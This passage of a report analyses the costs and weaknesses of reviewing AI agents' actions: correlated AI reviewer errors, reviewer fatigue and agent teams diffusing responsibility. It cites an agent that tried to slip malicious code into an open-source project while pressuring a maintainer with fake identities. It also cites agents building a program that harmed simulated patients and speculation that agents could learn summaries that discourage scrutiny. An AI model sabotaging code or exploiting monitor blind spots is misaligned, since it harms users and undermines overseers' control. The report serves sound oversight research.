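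A filter that flags more actions would not necessarily make human review more useful. Anthropic's classifier has a quick first stage that misses 6.6% of actions that exceed what the user wanted and wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage clears most of the wrong flags but lets a few more harmful actions through. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, a person who replaced the second stage would check about 860 actions instead of 48 and see only one more harmful action. Only about 1% of the actions checked would be harmful, so the low-prevalence effect would probably make the person miss more harmful actions than the one gained.

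### Reviewers built on similar models

An AI reviewer may share the misunderstanding that caused an agent's mistake. Suppose an agent assumes that a function returns London time when it actually returns local time. A reviewer built on the same model is likely to make the same assumption and approve the code.

Language models make similar mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, random errors would match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

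Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. Answering test questions differs from reviewing code, but programs written separately by different AI models also failed together more often than expected by chance.

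A second AI review can lose much of its benefit when both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If two AI reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. That share rises to 5.5% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

Using a reviewer from a different company should reduce the overlap, but the results for the most accurate models suggest that some will remain. The team should also give the reviewer different evidence from the agent's. For example, the reviewer could run the program with unusual inputs or compare the files before and after a command. In tests, Anthropic's classifier, a Claude model that checks Claude agents, did worse when it also saw the agents' explanations and the results of their actions.

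Measuring the overlap is much easier with AI reviewers than with people. Two AI reviewers can judge the same 1,000 planted faults in a copy of the codebase without delaying anyone's work, so the team does not have to wait months for enough results. The team should repeat the test whenever either model changes. A newer version of the software used in MASAI gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Conditions can also change while the model stays the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 British sites tried Google's mammography system on live cases without using it for decisions, the results showed that its threshold needed resetting.

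### Teams of agents that check less

Adding AI reviewers can also leave no agent responsible for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

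Programs built by teams usually caught fewer sepsis cases than those built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only one to five points with two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A more capable model therefore may not solve the problem, and a good result on one task may not carry over to another.

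Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for the others. Based on an AI model's reading of the agents' records, teams in the sepsis task were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in that task, but less in the news task. The AI model also had access to each program's performance, which may have biased its judgements, although its instructions required evidence from the records.

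None of the reviews the researchers tried consistently closed the gap. They tested a separate reviewer for each coder, reviews by fellow coders and reviews by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably work either.

Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file, including other coders' files. In another version, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the tasks. This table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught.

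| | Improvement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Written safety requirements | 15 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Both | 32 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |

The combination was also the most reliable remedy in the news task, although teams using Opus 4.6 still did eight points worse than a single agent. The study tested only Claude models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

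These agents did not get tired or bored, so the cause differs from fading human attention. The remedy is similar to one that made reviews faster at Meta, where each review was assigned to a named person. A team with several AI reviewers should make one of them responsible for testing the finished work and let it stop a release. If that reviewer also changes the code, as the safety leads could, someone else has to review its changes.

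## What these measures cost and where they suit the oversight of AI agents

A team with a limited budget has to choose among these measures. Mitchell and colleagues recommend many of them but give no costs, so the team has to estimate those itself. The example estimate below is for a company whose AI agents take 10,000 actions a day that a person could review, and all of its inputs are assumptions.

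| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Time per review | 5 minutes |
| Cost per review | $5, or $60 an hour |
| Reviewing time per person | 6 hours a day |
| Irreversible actions | 200 a day |
| Share of these that are faulty | 1% |
| One reviewer's hit rate | 60% |
| One reviewer's false alarm rate | 5% |
| Correlation between two reviewers' verdicts | 0.3 |

Checking all 10,000 actions would take 833 hours a day. That is the work of about 139 people, and it would cost $50,000.

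The company could instead review only the irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer or deleting a database that has no backup. These may be no more likely to be faulty than other actions, but nobody can undo the mistakes. Reviewing 200 of them takes three people and costs $1,000 a day. Two of the 200 are faulty, and the reviewers catch an average of 1.2, which works out to about $830 per faulty action caught.

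A blind second review of the same actions costs another $1,000 a day. If the reviewers' misses were independent, 16% of the faults would get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, 23.2% do, so the second review catches 0.34 extra faults a day, at roughly $3,000 each.

A second reviewer can add only what the first one missed. If m is the miss rate and ρ the correlation,

cost per extra fault = first reviewer's cost per fault ÷ [m × (1 − ρ)]

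Here the divisor is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so catching an extra fault costs about 3.6 times as much as catching one with the first reviewer. This ratio is larger when the first reviewer is better.

Arbitration adds a further cost. The two reviewers would disagree about 14 actions a day, 13 of them sound, and an arbitrator who spent 15 minutes on each would cost about $210 a day. If the arbitrator is right 80% of the time, the company stops 1.4 faults a day instead of 1.2, at a cost of about $6,000 for each extra fault stopped. It also holds up only about six sound actions a day, compared with ten when one person reviews alone. If either reviewer could stop an action without arbitration, the company would stop every fault that either one caught, but it would hold up about 16 sound actions a day.

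### How the price depends on the assumptions

This table shows the cost per fault caught, before arbitration.

| Share of actions that are faulty | First reviewer | Second reviewer, correlation 0 | Second reviewer, correlation 0.3 | Second reviewer, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $170 | $420 | $600 | $1,040 |
| 1% | $830 | $2,080 | $2,980 | $5,210 |
| 0.1% | $8,330 | $20,830 | $29,760 | $52,080 |

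The fault rate affects cost the most. If faults become ten times rarer, every cost rises tenfold, whereas raising the correlation from 0 to 0.6 makes a second review two and a half times as expensive. Costs at low fault rates are probably even higher than this, because reviewers tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

For the same reason, the assumed hit rate of 60% may be optimistic, since it is close to the rate in Yan's experiment, where faults were common. At the 13.6% hit rate of Anthropic's testers, the first reviewer would cost about $3,700 per fault caught, though people who only review could catch a much larger share.

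The number of irreversible actions changes the total bill but not the cost per fault. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used an AI model to classify almost a million actions that agents took through the company's programming interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, there would be 80 irreversible actions a day instead of 200, and reviewing each one once would cost $400 a day. The model saw each action in isolation, so it could have misjudged some.

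A team can also limit which actions need approval. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands freely, and needs approval to do anything outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. The agent took 9,280 within the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person, for a total of 60 hours at five minutes each. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, and the other three reached the user.

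The automatic reviewer rejected about 1% of the actions it checked. This is close to the fault rate assumed in the budget but does not confirm it, since some rejected actions may have been harmless and some approved ones faulty.

### How much damage a fault would do

A review is worth paying for if it prevents damage that would cost more than the review. If the average fault costs the company $2,000, the first reviewer is worth paying for at $830 per fault caught, but the second is not at $3,000. The average should include rare disasters. If 99 faults in 100 do no harm and one costs $500,000, the average is $5,000, and the second reviewer is worth paying for unless arbitration raises the price per fault above $5,000.

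The outages on Amazon's retail website in March 2026 suggest how expensive a bad change can be. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports that one outage led to 120,000 lost orders and another to 6.3 million. Even if Amazon earned only a dollar per order, the smaller outage would have cost it $120,000, though some customers presumably ordered later, which would reduce the loss. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code, so they illustrate the cost of failure in a critical system rather than the risk from agents.

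Amazon reportedly responded with 90 days of stricter checks on about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers had to get additional approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. The company denies that it now requires senior engineers to approve every AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level colleagues. Concentrating on critical systems makes sense under the budget above, because an extra review takes about as much effort on any system but prevents far more damage on a critical one.

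### Adding audits, calibration and rotation

Over a month of 20 working days, the three reviewers check 4,000 irreversible actions at a cost of $20,000. Forty of the actions are faulty, and the reviewers catch 24 of them and approve the other 16.

If the company also audits 300 random approvals a month, spending 15 minutes on each, the audit costs $4,500 a month. The sample will contain 1.3 wrong approvals on average, so even with a perfect auditor, each one found costs about $3,500 and is found after the damage is done. The audit is therefore worth the money only if it makes reviewers more careful or shows the company why they miss faults.

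A monthly calibration session takes an hour of each reviewer's time, which costs $180 for a team of three at $60 an hour. If two colleagues need 20 hours between them to prepare the cases, that adds $1,200. Preparation is therefore most of the cost for a team this small. A team of 30 could use the same cases, and its attendance would cost $1,800.

If reviewers rotate every six months with a two-week overlap, reviewing hours rise by about 8%, which costs an extra $1,600 a month. Breaks add no cost, because six hours of reviewing in an eight-hour day already leaves time for them.

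These measures do not catch faults directly, so the table shows how much each would have to raise the reviewers' hit rate to be as good value as a second reviewer, who catches extra faults at $3,000 each.

| Measure | Cost per month | Rise in hit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of 300 approvals | $4,500 | about 4 percentage points |
| Monthly calibration session | $1,380 | about 1 point |
| Rotation every six months | $1,600 | about 1 point |

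The required rise does not depend on the fault rate, because when faults are rarer, catching each one takes proportionally more second reviews. If a larger team reviewed ten times as many actions, the same 300 audits would need to raise the hit rate by only about 0.4 points, but each reviewer would be much less likely to be audited.

A rise of one to four points sounds achievable, but nobody has measured how much these practices help people who oversee agents, and a small team could not find out by itself. Planting two faults a day, with half an hour to prepare each, would cost the company about $1,400 a month, including reviewers' time on them. To detect a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 64%, it would need about 2,300 planted faults before the change and as many after it, and each set would take almost five years to collect. Planted faults can still warn the company of a collapse in scrutiny,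 but it has to choose between audits, calibration and rotation mainly on evidence from other fields.

### When more human review lets more danger through

The budget is based on the company hiring more reviewers as the number of reviews grows. Otherwise, each reviewer has to work faster. Three people who had to check all 10,000 actions in a day would have about six seconds for each.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026, Emre Turan models what happens when an automatic guard sends more and more actions to the same tiring reviewer. The guard gives each of 125 actions a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. A fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action. After a certain number of reviews, called the reviewer's capacity, the hit rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%:

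hit rate = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews and down to 20% by the 65th.

If the threshold is high, the guard therefore allows some dangerous actions without asking anyone, but if it is low, the guard sends them to a reviewer who may be too tired to notice the danger. Turan tried different thresholds to find what share of actions the guard should send to the reviewer.

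| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When more than the best share of actions is sent to the reviewer, the extra ones are mostly harmless, and checking them uses up attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous ones.

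Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the result follows from that assumption. English mammogram readers caught as large a share of cancers late in a long session as early on. If agent reviewers were like them, the best policy in the model would be to send people every action. The 125 actions are also unusual, because Turan chose many of them to be hard to judge and labelled two-thirds as dangerous. The figures of 64% and 72% therefore don't apply to a real team, which should send people a far smaller share because far fewer of its agents' actions are dangerous.

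The reviewer in the model also works alone and never recovers. If three people with a capacity of 50 shared the 125 actions, each would check about 42 and none would tire. The limit therefore applies to each person, and adding reviewers raises the number of actions that humans can usefully check. Each of the three reviewers in the budget checks about 67 actions a day. In the model, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 would fall to 66% by the end of the day, but a lunch break that fully restored their attention would prevent any decline.

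### The dispute over approving every action

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, expects people who approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. In June 2026, he told The Register that humans "are not terribly consistent" (*Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He compares reviewers to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but grow less disciplined after weeks of false alarms.

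The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* describes the company's alternative, which Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and logs record whom it was acting for. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent is responsible, even if nobody approved the script. Amazon also limits what agents can do, using permissions that depend on the task and fixed rules against destructive actions.

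Google, Microsoft and IBM propose different things, although the article presents them as agreeing with Amazon. A Google Cloud executive describes cyber defence led by AI and overseen by people. IBM wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development and warns that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". Presumably, IBM worries that a company could blame the person who clicked "approve".

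Users' behaviour supports part of Brandwine's case. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had told Codex to allow every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Others switch to a mode with no restrictions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Adding more prompts may therefore reduce oversight, because people turn them off.

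However, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell agents, and agents are more useful to customers when they stop less often. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, also thinks that constantly asking people to approve actions does not work. But he points out that Anthropic's automatic check still missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of the company's security claims. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

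Holding someone responsible after an agent deletes a database does not restore it. Accountability may persuade people to give their agents narrower permissions, but formal accountability made no significant difference to professional pilots in a simulator study. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, still supports human approval. Its *re:Invent 2025* advises customers on which decisions call for a person and how to move towards "justified autonomy" as their systems mature.

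Mitchell and colleagues agree that people stop paying attention to repeated prompts, but they blame system design and working conditions. They argue that developers should treat overseers' needs as being as important as agents' capabilities. For example, an agent could finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions as a whole. Employers would provide breaks, rotation and training, and stop rewarding reviewers for speed.

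Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent's user has to follow a plan as it unfolds and authorise its steps. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these would help, but warn that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust an agent too much.

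A third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary because agents will be so well aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that poor oversight could make agents worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, so if tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward agents for producing smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that it has happened.

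The two sides differ less than they seem. Mitchell and colleagues also want fixed limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that people are asked only about decisions that need human judgement. Brandwine objects mainly to repeated approvals. Neither position supports asking a person about thousands of routine actions, but both allow asking about a few dangerous ones.

They disagree about whether better design could make frequent approvals reliable. The more informative prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested cut approvals of unsafe requests by more than half, which favours Mitchell's side. But half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, and no published study appears to have tested such prompts over a long working day in which perhaps one action in a thousand is dangerous.

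Many users already supervise agents without approving each step. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and many other interruptions happened because the agent was slow or stuck. The figures do not show whether these users catch dangerous actions, and an interruption can come too late if the action is irreversible.

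*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory, concludes that overseers need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it and intervene in time. A permission prompt gives a person control at the right moment but often too little information, while a log gives plenty of information but only after the agent has acted. A team therefore has to choose its measures separately for each kind of review.

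### Matching the measures to the work

Teams that use permission prompts should first reduce their number. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to adjust the sandbox if too many mundane actions need review, for instance by allowing one specific test command instead of everything that begins with "python". Quick approvals can still be expensive. Suppose a person spends ten seconds on each prompt, one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, and the person catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Each catch then costs about $1,200, not counting interruptions to the person's other work.

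Pull requests can wait, so they suit double review better. In the earlier example, where 10% of pull requests were faulty, a second reviewer needed about 13 hours to find each extra fault, or roughly $800 at $60 an hour. Human review of code can also stop deliberate sabotage. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes an incident during a UK AI Security Institute test, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. A human reviewer caught the attempt. The institute warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. One success does not show how often reviewers catch sabotage, but it does show why they should not rely on an agent's own account of a change.

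Flagged records contain many more faults than ordinary work. If one in six is faulty, as in the earlier filter example, a second reviewer finds an extra fault for about $180 at five minutes per record, or about $1,070 at half an hour. Double review is therefore often better value for flagged records than anywhere else. The reviewers never see what the filter let through, so the team also needs to audit a random sample of unflagged records.

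For rare irreversible actions, the team should first try to make them reversible. An agent could move files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them. If this removed half of the 200 daily actions from the budget, it would save $500 a day with one reviewer and $1,000 with two. The remaining actions need approval before they happen, because an audit can only find the damage afterward.

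Without trials on people who oversee AI agents, the ratings in the table rest mostly on evidence from other kinds of work.

| Work to review | Measure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Fewer prompts | Moderate. Testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session, though different testers reached that point. |
| Permission prompts | Shifts of 20 to 40 minutes | Weak. Airport screeners declined only when they worked fast. |
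| Permission prompts | Planted faults with individual feedback | Moderate. Expecting feedback reduced loafing in laboratory pairs. |
| Pull requests | A named reviewer | Weak. Reviews at Meta became faster, but the test did not measure defects. |
| Pull requests | Blind second review of risky changes | Moderate. A small code-inspection experiment and large breast-screening studies support it. |
| Pull requests | Staggered rotation | Weak. Results from inspectors, lenders and auditors conflict. |
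| Pull requests | Random audits by outsiders | Moderate against dishonest reporting, weak against fading attention. |
| Flagged records | Calibration sessions | Weak. Laboratory searchers found more targets but raised more false alarms. |
| Flagged records | Blind second review | Moderate, from breast screening. |
| Flagged records | Audit of unflagged records | Strong as a way to measure what the filter misses, untested as a way to keep reviewers careful. |
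| Rare irreversible actions | Blind approval by two people | Moderate for catching mistakes, from breast screening. |
| Rare irreversible actions | Random choice of approvers | Weak. The case for it rests on bribery experiments with mixed results. |
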